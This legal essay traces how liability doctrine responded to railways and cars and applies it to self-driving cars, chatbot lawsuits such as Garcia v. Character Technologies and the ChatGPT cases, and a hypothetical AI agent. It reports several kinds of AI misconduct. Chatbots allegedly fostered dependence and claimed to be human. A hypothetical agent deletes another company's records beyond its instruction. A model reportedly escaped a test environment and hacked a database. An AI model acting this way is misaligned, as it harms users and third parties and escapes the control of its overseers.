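Gifford offers a more specific prediction about the choice between strict liability and no-fault. Strict liability is more likely when a claim is hard to prove but large, and no-fault is more likely when a claim is hard to prove relative to the sum at stake. Manufacturing defects and ordinary car accidents fit this fairly well. Factory accidents fit only if the claims are measured by the small sums employers had been paying rather than by the injuries, many of which were terrible.

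Other historians give ideas a larger role. White connects negligence with a new emphasis on individual freedom, as well as with the growing number of accidents between strangers. John Fabian Witt argues that nineteenth-century liberals saw damages as a restriction on the defendant's liberty, justified only if the defendant had done something wrong. Gifford replies that industrialisation encouraged this liberalism, so technology was still the underlying cause. That may be true, but if every rival explanation counts as an effect of technology, his theory becomes hard to disprove.

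### A forecast for self-driving cars

Gifford applied his model to self-driving cars in 2018. He expected accidents to fall by 90% or more if everyone used them, and by much less while people still drove other cars. He thought the remaining accidents would probably be worse, because the cars would travel faster and closer together, although he cited another scholar who thought they might be milder. He considered the cars extremely useful, partly because children and disabled people could travel alone.

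Proof would depend on whether the cars recorded what happened. If two cars without recorders collided, investigators might have to examine the software in both, the messages between them and the roadside equipment. They might also have to find out whether a passenger had taken over at the wrong moment.

Gifford therefore predicted a scheme similar to workers' compensation. Manufacturers and the organisations responsible for the road equipment would pay into a common fund, and victims would collect limited sums without showing who had caused the accident. He thought only Congress could make this work, because manufacturers sell nationally and would still face ordinary lawsuits in any state that had not joined. He also expected fierce opposition from injury lawyers, many of whom depend on car accidents for their income.

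Gifford's forecast does not follow neatly from his model. Suppose 1,000 claims averaging $20,000 become 100 claims averaging $40,000. The total falls from $20 million to $4 million, but each claim is more worth litigating, which by his own reasoning makes strict liability more likely. He leaves that possibility open in his conclusion, where he writes that the choice of liability rule should depend on how far people trust regulators to keep the cars safe and how much they want to subsidise the technology. His timing was also too optimistic, since he reported that fully autonomous cars should be widely available to consumers by 2021.

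Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin also called for a new legal regime for automated vehicles. *Commuting to Mars*, a response to their article, objects that they make a definite proposal for an uncertain future. It also points out that workers' compensation, which apparently inspired the proposal, is governed by state law and varies from state to state.

Others doubted that the law needed replacing. Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* argues that existing tort and contract law can handle nearly all the questions these cars raise. Casey likewise disputes the common view that robots will overwhelm the law of negligence and design defects. Data & Society's *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* traces the history of autopilot and cruise control, in which people kept holding humans responsible even as machines took over more of the work, and concludes that a legal crisis is unlikely.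 That history is a counterexample to the idea that every major change in technology brings a major change in liability, but it is weaker evidence about cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

### Graham's five themes

Graham describes five patterns in how courts respond to new technologies, but he does not try to predict which liability rule courts will adopt. Railways were not among his main examples, so they are a partial test of whether the patterns hold more widely.

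He argues that the first cases may be unlike the later ones, yet their rules can last surprisingly long. Early car suits were often about horses. In *Indiana Springs Co. v. Brown*, a car came towards a gentle horse at 20 miles an hour on the approach to a bridge. The horse had never met a car and took fright. California's highest court was still citing *Nason* in 1997, but mainly the idea that a driver is liable only for carelessness had survived from it, and that idea suited collisions just as well. An early rule can also disappear quickly, as the one in *Goodman* did.

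He also argues that judges choose analogies based on how things look, and that these analogies don't last. The broken mail coach in *Winterbottom* resembled a car with a broken wheel, and the comparison helped Cadillac win in 1915, but the same court reversed itself four years later. The stagecoach analogy worked much better for train and aeroplane passengers who could not see what had gone wrong. In those cases judges compared who controlled the vehicle and who had the evidence, which had changed much less than the vehicles.

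Scholars have compared self-driving cars to elevators, autopilots and human beings. *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability* argues that horses are a better analogy, because a horse can also perceive and interpret its surroundings. Graham's criticism may not apply to this analogy, since it compares behaviour rather than appearance, but it still leaves out the manufacturer that designed the car's software.

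Graham also observes that it can be hard to separate a technology's unreasonable risks from its benefits. In *Wing*, the judges declined to say whether motor buses or horse buses were safer. This problem is much smaller when the product is badly made, because defects such as the rotten spokes in *MacPherson* or a snail in a bottle of ginger beer have no benefits to weigh.

The fourth theme is that the claims of a technology's first users are harder to identify and win. Walter Wilson could not rely on res ipsa loquitur after his plane crashed in 1929, partly because the court thought the public knew too little about airlines. American Airlines had been flying the Electra for only eleven days when one crashed in 1959, but a judge still allowed the inference of negligence. By then courts had decades of experience with other airliners. Claims may therefore be easier to win when the technology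 is a new model of a familiar machine than when it is a new kind of machine.

Finally, Graham expects an early shortage of claims because injured people and their lawyers do not know whether they can win. Washington State's experience is consistent with this, since employers' liability cases in its highest court increased sharply after the court began to rule for workers. The early shortage of American railway claims supports the explanation less clearly, because many victims could not testify or pay a lawyer even if they were confident about the law. The Rochester laundry, on the other hand, sued over a small loss with no reported car case to rely on. However, its lawyer could make a reasonable guess at how a judge would rule from older cases about bicycles and streetcars that had frightened horses.

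## AI systems in court, 2018–2026

Oscar Nilsson had no reported case about self-driving cars to rely on when he sued General Motors in January 2018. A month earlier he had been riding his motorcycle in San Francisco behind a Chevrolet Bolt that Cruise, a GM subsidiary, was testing in automated mode with a backup driver at the wheel. He alleged that the car began to change lanes, then swerved back after he rode forward and knocked him down. GM said the car had abandoned the lane change because a gap in the traffic was closing, and that Nilsson had moved up beside it too soon.

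Nilsson claimed that the car had driven negligently, as a person might, and did not allege a product defect. The two sides settled later in 2018, so no judge had to decide whether the law allows such a claim. Few later suits have produced a ruling on the law.

| Case | Harm | Suit filed | First ruling on the law | Latest known position | System, and whether it was still on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
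| Nilsson v. General Motors | December 2017 | January 2018 | None | Settled, 2018 | Cruise test car, never on sale |
| Benavides v. Tesla | April 2019 | 2021 | June 2025 | Verdict of $243 million, August 2025; appeal pending in July 2026 | Autopilot in a 2019 car; still on offer in 2025, with updated software |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | February 2024 | October 2024 | May 2025 | Settled by June 2026 | Character.AI app, still on offer; model version not identified |
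| Raine v. OpenAI | April 2025 | August 2025 | None known | Pending with similar suits | GPT-4o, which left ChatGPT in February 2026 |
| Florida State University suits | April 2025 | One in August 2026 | None known | OpenAI asked for dismissal of one suit in September 2026 | ChatGPT, whose default model in April 2025 was GPT-4o |

### A verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

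In June 2025 a federal judge in Miami let the claims about Autopilot's design and warnings go to a jury. Two months later the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one by the website Electrek. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant.

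Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the appeal court to cancel the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that very large awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial judge should have applied a three-to-one limit in Florida law. A limit based on Tesla's share of the compensation would cut the punitive damages to $129 million and the total to about $172 million. But the victims' full losses, before the jury split them between Tesla and McGee, were about $130 million, so a limit based on those losses would be about $390 million and would leave the punitive award unchanged.

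In February 2025, a Florida state appeal court ruled in *Tesla v. Banner* that the family of a man who died in another 2019 Autopilot crash could not ask a jury for punitive damages. This is a rare appellate decision about an automated system that hurt someone, but the court did not decide whether Autopilot was defective.

### The Character.AI ruling

Character.AI is an app in which people exchange messages with AI characters. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted, withdrew from his usual life and had sexual conversations with some of the characters. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after messaging a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024.

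The companies asked Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* At that stage a judge assumes that everything in the complaint is true and decides only whether it would amount to a valid claim, so Conway's 2025 ruling did not decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death. She dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, and let the claims for negligence, defective design and failure to warn continue.

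### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The companies' broadest argument was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole suit. According to AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct when role playing chatbots allegedly harm minors*, their motion to dismiss relied on many earlier cases in which judges had thrown out claims that films, games or other media had led a young person to suicide or murder. The companies also argued that Character.AI's users have a right to receive what the characters write.

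Conway agreed that the company could raise its users' rights. The Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers, and she thought Character Technologies was in a similar position. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The companies had compared their characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games and to people on social media, both of which have received constitutional protection. Conway wanted to know how their characters were similar to these. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and music, and the companies had not explained why words assembled by a language model do the same.

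She also drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media. Barrett thought a platform expresses a view when its staff write an algorithm to remove certain posts. She was less sure about a platform that asks a language model to remove whatever is "hateful", because perhaps no human chose which opinions to exclude.

Free-speech advocates disliked the ruling. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the civil-liberties group FIRE, calls Conway's analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says her answer is wrong. They have a reasonable point about listeners, because a reader can learn from a paragraph or be moved by it whether or not a person wrote it, and Conway accepted that users may have rights of their own. But Character Technologies did not choose the particular sentences Sewell read, so it is harder to say whose expression a damages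 award would punish. Conway left the question open, and the company could have raised it again with more evidence.

Winning that argument might not have ended the case anyway. A company that fails to check its users' ages is not obviously saying anything.

### Product, service or ideas

Strict liability for defects applies only to products. If a chatbot is a service, an injured person normally has to prove negligence. Florida follows section 402A of the second *Restatement*, whose examples of products are physical things such as cars, water heaters and chairs.

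American courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. Conway cited unsuccessful claims over the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons* and over violent video games. In 1991, a federal appeal court in California held that the information in an encyclopedia of mushrooms was not a product, after two people relied on the book, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court distinguished flight charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass.

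Courts have split over whether software is a product. In 2023 a California state judge described Facebook as more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state allowed product liability claims over particular functions of social media platforms. A Florida trial court had ruled in 2022 that Lyft's app was a product. The plaintiff, who was hit by a Lyft driver, blamed the app for distracting the driver, not for any idea it conveyed.

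Conway followed the Florida approach. She held that Character.AI is a product where Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not where they arise from ideas or expressions within it. The design defects Garcia alleged included the lack of age checks, the lack of any way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms.

The distinction works well for age checks, which a company can add without changing what the characters say, but less well for mannerisms. Many of the characters allegedly insisted that they were real people, which they could do only in words. A judge could call that a design choice, because the company built the characters to seem human, or expression, because the harm came from what Sewell read. A plaintiff can reframe nearly every complaint about a language model's content as a complaint about the training or filtering that produced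 it. Conway accepted this to some extent, reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. If other judges accept it without limit, the rule that ideas are not products will give chatbot companies little protection.

### Duty, and the maker of a component

The companies also argued that they owed Sewell no duty. In Florida, people are not normally liable for failing to prevent a suicide unless they had taken custody of the person, as a hospital does, and Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had taken custody of Sewell. But Florida also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others, if they can control that risk. Garcia alleged that the companies knew about the dangers before they released the app, and Conway held that this allegation was enough.

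Google objected that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. The app's founders had worked on an earlier chatbot, LaMDA, at Google, and Garcia alleged that the model behind the app was first built there and could not have run without Google's specialised processors. Conway said that Google would not be responsible just because Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had published. But on Garcia's fuller account, Google could be liable for making a component and helping to build it into the finished product. In *MacPherson*, Cardozo had left open whether the supplier of Buick's wheel would be liable on similar grounds.

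Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted the wrongdoing. Google's researchers had allegedly warned about the dangers of models like LaMDA, and its cloud services were tailored to Character Technologies. She contrasted this with a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter liable for helping terrorists who had used the same features as everyone else.

The Garcia decision did not set a binding precedent, because other courts need not follow a federal trial judge, although Garcia's lawyer said that it "sets a new precedent" (Claims Journal, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide*, 2025). No appeal court reviewed the decision. FIRE explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a suit. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026)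 reports that Character.AI had settled by June 2026.

The ruling may still have encouraged other plaintiffs. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman predicted that it would and wondered whether such early wins were giving plaintiffs false hope.

### Section 230 and a company's own model

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives website owners a further defence. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from "another information content provider". If a customer posts a false review of a restaurant, the restaurant can sue the customer but generally not the website.

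A chatbot's reply comes from the company's own model. The Communications Decency Act defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, and plaintiffs argue that this describes OpenAI when ChatGPT generates an answer. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar in 2023, during oral argument in a case about YouTube's recommendations.

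The defence can argue that a model learns from text other people wrote and responds to what the user types, so its output resembles the extracts a search engine displays. This argument is fairly persuasive if someone pastes in a false accusation and asks the chatbot to correct the spelling, but much weaker if the chatbot invents the accusation or composes a new reply to a distressed teenager.

The more a company describes AI output as its own expression to claim First Amendment protection, the harder it is to argue under Section 230 that the information came from somebody else. Character Technologies partly avoided this problem by relying on its users' right to receive the output.

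Stan reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. *Garcia* only weakly supports this claim, because the defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment and the argument that the app was not a product. Even if every court rejects the defence, plaintiffs still have to prove their claims.

### The ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists their claims, which include strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn. In November two groups of lawyers filed seven more suits in California's state courts.

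Five of these first eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The lawyers behind the seven later suits allege that ChatGPT encouraged users to depend on it by storing intimate details about them, imitating empathy, agreeing with them too readily and keeping conversations going. They call all of these design defects. Tech Justice Law, which represents several of the plaintiffs, identifies the product in its *Case Update* as GPT-4o, one of the models that ran ChatGPT.

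Those lawyers asked for a single judge to handle the cases together, partly because there was so little appellate authority and separate judges might contradict one another. OpenAI supported the request, while Adam's father and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another case, opposed it. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted it in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which by then covered twelve suits. He also paused all twelve, including any challenge to the legal basis of the claims, until a judge had been assigned to them, so the Raines, who had sued first, had to wait with everyone else. Ten days after the order, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

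Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits on 16 October and expected them to join the coordinated cases. The father of 15-year-old Mathias Habib alleges that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT over three months persuaded his son that life was suffering. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say the chatbot manipulated them into psychosis, from which they are recovering. No court has tested any of these allegations.

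A suit from later that month also raises the product question, but the alleged harm came from ChatGPT's advice itself rather than from emotional dependence or missing age checks. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. OpenAI could compare the schedule to the mushroom encyclopedia, while her parents could compare it to a flight chart because it gave technical instructions, and could add that ChatGPT had prepared it for one person.

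### When a user harms someone else

The Raines and the Habibs are suing over harm to someone who used ChatGPT, while other plaintiffs say a user harmed someone else. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. One suit, in state court, concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death. The administrator of Soelberg's estate filed a second suit in federal court in December 2025, which focuses on his suicide.

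OpenAI asked the federal judge to pause that case until the state courts had finished. He refused on 13 April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The state and federal courts could therefore answer the same legal questions differently. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or what duty OpenAI owed.

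At common law, people usually don't have to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but there are exceptions. In 1976 California's highest court held that a therapist who knows, or ought to know, that a patient poses a serious threat to another person must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Judges have also held people liable for negligent entrustment when they lent a car to someone they knew to be a reckless driver. In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman who says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her has pleaded a version of negligent entrustment, along with negligence and strict liability.

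OpenAI says it suspended the man's account on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation, but the plaintiff's lawyer says the company had refused to act for months. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that, days after she sued, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over the man's chat logs. The order was a temporary measure to protect her, not a finding that OpenAI was liable.

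Knowledge is also central to the litigation over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October a widow told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A survivor had brought a separate federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). The court does not appear to have ruled on OpenAI's motion by early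 December.

OpenAI's scale gives it an argument that a therapist would not have. The company reported over 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Suppose 700 of them, one in a million, are planning violence, and an automated monitor catches 99% of those 700 but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The monitor would flag about 7 million people, of whom only about one in 10,000 would be dangerous. A duty to report everyone flagged would overwhelm the police and expose many private conversations.

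Plaintiffs can answer that the duty need not go so far, since OpenAI could stop a conversation, suspend an account or have a person review the most alarming cases without calling the police. OpenAI also has a record of what each user typed, whereas someone who lends out a car seldom knows where the driver intends to go. Under the Florida rule that Conway applied to Character.AI, a duty depends on foreseeable risk and control, which helps these plaintiffs. But in *Garcia* the person at risk was the user, and requiring a chatbot's maker to protect everyone its users might meet would extend the duty further.

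On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it is seeking to hold Altman personally liable. In September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an emergency order to stop the company developing new models (Bonifacic, 2026, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). Less than three months earlier, Uthmeier had argued in the Tesla appeal that excessive punitive damages hold back innovation.

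### Many suits and few appeals

No official body counts these cases. In early November 2025, *Tracker of tort lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025), a list kept by the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, included six product liability suits, five of them against Character.AI and Google, and six defamation suits. By the following June, Stan counted more than 20 suits pending against OpenAI alone. At least five more followed between August and October: the Florida survivor's, the three that Tech Justice Law announced and the one about epilepsy medication. If none of the earlier suits had ended, OpenAI was facing at least 26 by December 2026. The true figure is probably higher, since plaintiffs' lawyers do not announce every case.

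Appellate rulings are much rarer. *Banner* dealt only with punitive damages, and the *Benavides* appeal was undecided when the attorneys general filed their brief. None of the chatbot suits described here appears to have produced an appellate decision on whether a chatbot is a product, whether its output is speech, whether Section 230 applies or who is owed a duty. Edelson PC (2026), which also represents plaintiffs in suits over a February shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, wrote in May that courts were still working through the threshold questions.

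English courts have decided even less. The best-known English judgment about generative AI, *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), concerned copyright and trade marks, and there seems to be no reported decision on who must pay when a chatbot or a self-driving car injures someone. Driverless cars reached English roads later than American roads, which may explain part of the difference, but not the lack of chatbot cases, because ChatGPT has been available in England since its launch in 2022.

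## How the old doctrines apply to AI

Courts have issued so few rulings on AI that lawyers have to use older cases to predict what a court would do. Most suits so far concern deaths and injuries, but AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little or no supervision, can also cause purely financial harm.

Suppose a delivery firm and a wholesaler both rent space on a warehouse company's computer system but have no contract with each other. The delivery firm uses an AI agent that runs on a model developed by another company. One of the firm's employees tells the agent to free up storage by removing the firm's old duplicate files, but the agent also deletes the wholesaler's order records. The wholesaler spends $30,000 rebuilding the records and loses $170,000 in profit on orders it cannot fill. It could sue the delivery firm, the model's developer, or both.

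### Negligence by the firm and by the developer

The agent's account could delete anything on the system, and the delivery firm could have given it a more limited one. Suppose the limited account would have cost $500 in staff time, and that without it there was a 1% chance of a $200,000 loss. Under Learned Hand's formula, the firm was careless, because the $500 precaution would have cost less than the expected loss of $2,000. If the agent's log lists the instructions it received and every command it ran, the facts should be easy to prove.

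The firm could answer that it had no reason to expect the danger, especially if the developer had advertised the agent as safe for shared systems. Herbosch (2025) argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that users should bear more responsibility the better they understand the risk. For example, a doctor who knows how often an AI tool makes mistakes should not be able to put all the blame on its developer. A clear warning about shared systems would therefore strengthen the wholesaler's case against the firm and weaken its case against the developer.

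To win against the developer, the wholesaler must show that a reasonable company would have tested for this behaviour, or trained the model to check who owns a file before deleting it. The evidence is mainly the developer's test results, customer complaints and internal messages. The wholesaler can demand these during the lawsuit but will probably need an expert to interpret them. Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that such experts may be hard to find. Many independent specialists used to work for the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them, or rely on them for access to models.

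He nevertheless defends negligence as the main basis of liability for foundation models, which are large models adaptable to many uses. He argues that no other form of liability covers all the ways these models can do harm, and that strict liability would discourage useful models. But he thinks judges need to extend negligence law in two ways. He also thinks governments must regulate developers, partly because the fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason not to look for dangers in their own models.

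It may be impossible to find out why the model deleted the records. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), argue that this "black box" problem is less serious than it seems, because the tests for negligence and design defects are objective. The jury has to judge the developer's conduct or the product's design, not the model's "state of mind". MacPherson likewise won against Buick without having to explain exactly how the spokes of his wheel broke.

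Even under objective legal tests, a claimant must prove causation. Suppose the developer should have tested for another month, but experts put the chance that this would have caught the fault at only 40%. The wholesaler would normally recover nothing, because it must show that the extra testing would more likely than not have prevented the loss.

Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice. Some courts award damages for a "loss of chance" when a doctor's carelessness may have changed the outcome. If there were a 40% chance that carelessness caused the wholesaler's $200,000 loss, the wholesaler would receive $80,000. At 60%, it would receive $120,000, although the ordinary rule would give it the full $200,000. The rule therefore helps plaintiffs with weak evidence of causation but gives less to those with stronger evidence.

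At least in California, neither company could avoid liability by blaming the AI agent. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 California statute that stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

### When the only loss is money

Even if the wholesaler proved carelessness, it might recover nothing. American negligence law generally does not require people to take care to avoid causing strangers "pure" economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury to the plaintiff's person or property. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the people who had hired a steamboat could not recover for losing the use of it after a dry dock carelessly damaged its propeller. Four years later, in *Ultramares v. Touche*, Cardozo rejected a lender's negligence claim against accountants whose careless audit had led it to give credit to their client.

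If the defendant damages the plaintiff's own property, however, the plaintiff can usually recover the resulting financial losses. The wholesaler's claim therefore depends largely on whether a judge regards the deleted records as its property, and American courts have not settled that question for data in general. If the judge does, the wholesaler can claim up to $200,000. If the judge thinks the only relevant property is the warehouse company's computers, the wholesaler is in the same position as the people who had hired the steamboat.

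Ramakrishnan calls gaps like this "remedial black holes". He imagines a well-known stock trader whose parrot escapes and repeats what sound like market tips. A stranger who loses money by following them has no claim against the trader. Most people would feel differently if a company carelessly released an AI agent that swindled strangers, but current law treats the two cases alike.

His first extension of negligence law would fill part of this gap. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. He bases this duty partly on developers' safety promises to governments and partly on their having made the agents. He also cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee responsible,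 although the loss was purely financial. The bank knew, or should have known, that this employee might commit fraud.

Courts limit claims for economic loss because one mistake can cost many people money. Ramakrishnan replies that the duty he proposes would be narrow. He rejects a general duty to prevent fraud because it would let victims sue a programming teacher whose former student turned to online crime.

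The narrowness could also defeat the wholesaler's claim. The claim would be strong if the log showed that the agent had identified the records as another company's and deleted them anyway. If the agent had mistaken them for duplicates, its behaviour would look more like a clerk's error than a crime.

### Can the deletion itself be evidence of carelessness?

The wholesaler could use res ipsa loquitur to avoid proving exactly what the developer did wrong. Casey compares a robot's software to the upper floor of the shop in *Byrne v. Boadle*. In Casey's view, a person hit by a robot does not need to find the faulty line of code, just as Byrne did not need to know what had happened upstairs.

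Casey's evidence comes from California, where at least 120 accidents involved autonomous vehicles between 2014 and September 2018. The vehicle was driving itself in 86 of them. He reports that investigators assigned blame in every case by reconstructing what had happened, without access to the software. They blamed the automated system in only two of the 86.

An agent's log would also show what happened, but it might not show who was at fault. Investigators of a road accident can apply traffic rules, such as stopping for a red light, but there are no equivalent rules for deleting files. Any of three parties could also be at fault: the developer, which trained the model; the delivery firm, which chose the account; or the warehouse company, which let one customer's account delete another customer's records.

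Casey would replace the requirement of exclusive control with a test of whether the evidence sufficiently rules out other people's actions as the cause. If the firm had used a limited account and the agent had found a way around the limits, the case against the developer would be much stronger.

The inference of negligence also depends on how often such accidents happen when everyone has been careful, which is hard to know for a new model. Casey answers that res ipsa loquitur gives the developer a reason to produce its records. A developer can rebut the inference with good evidence of careful testing, and a jury may reasonably make a developer without such evidence pay.

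A pattern of similar failures would help the wholesaler. *Machines Without Principals* (Vladeck 2014) describes the litigation over Toyota cars that drivers said had accelerated by themselves. Toyota had received more than 60,000 complaints, but engineers never identified a specific defect. An Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million in 2013 anyway, and Toyota then took steps to settle about 400 other injury cases. If the developer had received hundreds of reports of its agents deleting other people's files, the wholesaler could similarly argue from that pattern, even without identifying a specific defect.

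Ramakrishnan's second extension adapts this inference to AI. If a model clearly "malfunctioned", for example by doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

The developer would still have a defence, which it would not have under true strict liability. In practice the result could be close to strict liability, since jurors who have just heard about outrageous behaviour may not listen to evidence about testing procedures. The wholesaler would again have difficulty showing that the deletion was a malfunction and not a reasonable reading of a vague instruction.

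### Was the agent defective?

The wholesaler would bring a design-defect claim against the developer, since the delivery firm only used the agent. It would first have to persuade the court that the agent is a product. Judge Conway accepted this for some of the claims against Character.AI, but according to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. The limits on purely financial loss could also apply, because product liability covers harm to people and property.

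If the claim got past these obstacles, most courts would compare the risks and benefits of a safer design. Suppose the agent's wrongful deletions cost outsiders $2 million a year across all the firms that use it, and that asking for confirmation before bulk deletions would prevent $1.5 million of those losses but cost users $1 million in lost time. The design is then defective because it lacks the confirmation step. If the interruptions would instead cost users $3 million, the design is not defective and the wholesaler loses. An expert could test the alternative by running the same model thousands of times with and without the confirmation step, which would cost much less than crash-testing cars.

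Ramakrishnan objects to relying on product law for several reasons. Developers do not design a model the way engineers design a fuel tank, because an automated process of trial and error sets the numbers that determine its behaviour. Much of a developer's care goes into testing the model before release and monitoring it afterwards. If an employee of the developer ignored an alert about the deletions, there might be nothing wrong with the product.

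Sharkey has argued that plaintiffs can use a developer's choices about testing and training data as evidence in a product claim. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks jurors would understand the evidence better if the judge simply asked them whether the developer had been careful.

Product liability covers only things that a company sells or distributes. Ramakrishnan recounts that an OpenAI model escaped from a closed test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company's online database. He argues that product liability does not cover harm done by models that developers use only internally, but negligence can.

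Finally, product law developed to protect consumers, and the wholesaler was not the developer's customer. In 1998 a federal appeal court rejected claims by people injured by fertiliser that somebody had turned into a weapon, partly because they had not shown that the fertiliser was more dangerous than a farmer would expect. The delivery firm might similarly be happy with an agent that deletes files aggressively, since some of the files at risk belong to other people.

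Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, is more willing to apply product law. He thinks that today's agents have much in common with ordinary products and that AI is not unusual enough to need a new legal system. The developer is usually in the best position to make agents safer and can include the cost of doing so in the price. He would therefore only adjust existing law, for example by treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Under that rule, the developer would be strictly liable if it had trained the model on examples that mislabelled shared folders as private.

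MacPherson's wheel is a difficult comparison because it differed from sound wheels of the same design, whereas every copy of a model comes from the same training data. People could also blame almost any mistake on examples missing from that data. Herbosch's argument rests on incentives, because the developer chooses the data and outsiders can rarely detect its flaws. But a court would still have to decide what data was adequate, which is hard to do without asking what a reasonable developer would have used.

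### Strict liability for dangerous or unexplained behaviour

The wholesaler would almost certainly fail if it argued that using the agent was an abnormally dangerous activity. It would have to show that agents pose a high risk even when people use them carefully, and a limited account would have removed most of the risk here. Many businesses use software to manage files, and the third *Restatement* excludes any activity in common usage. Courts have also generally refused to apply this kind of liability to sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to the people who use them.

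Some scholars want strict liability for the most dangerous AI capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. The law professor Gabriel Weil goes further and argues that tort law, with a large role for strict liability, should be the centrepiece of AI governance. The main objection, as with useful railways, is that a developer may withdraw a worthwhile model if it has to pay for all the harm the model does but cannot charge for all the good. Weil replies that governments should reward those wider benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes.

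Ramakrishnan doubts that subsidies could be precise enough. Suppose the ability to delete files earns the developer $1 million a year, saves users another $5 million that the developer cannot charge for, and causes $2 million in losses that no reasonable precaution would prevent. The feature does more good than harm, but under strict liability the developer loses $1 million a year by offering it. A general subsidy of $10 million would not give the developer a reason to offer the feature, because it would receive the money either way. Only a payment tied to the feature would work, and the government would need to calculate one for each of a model's many uses.

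His argument about what developers would do is persuasive, but under it people like the wholesaler would bear the $2 million. Bramwell objected to this kind of result in the railway cases.

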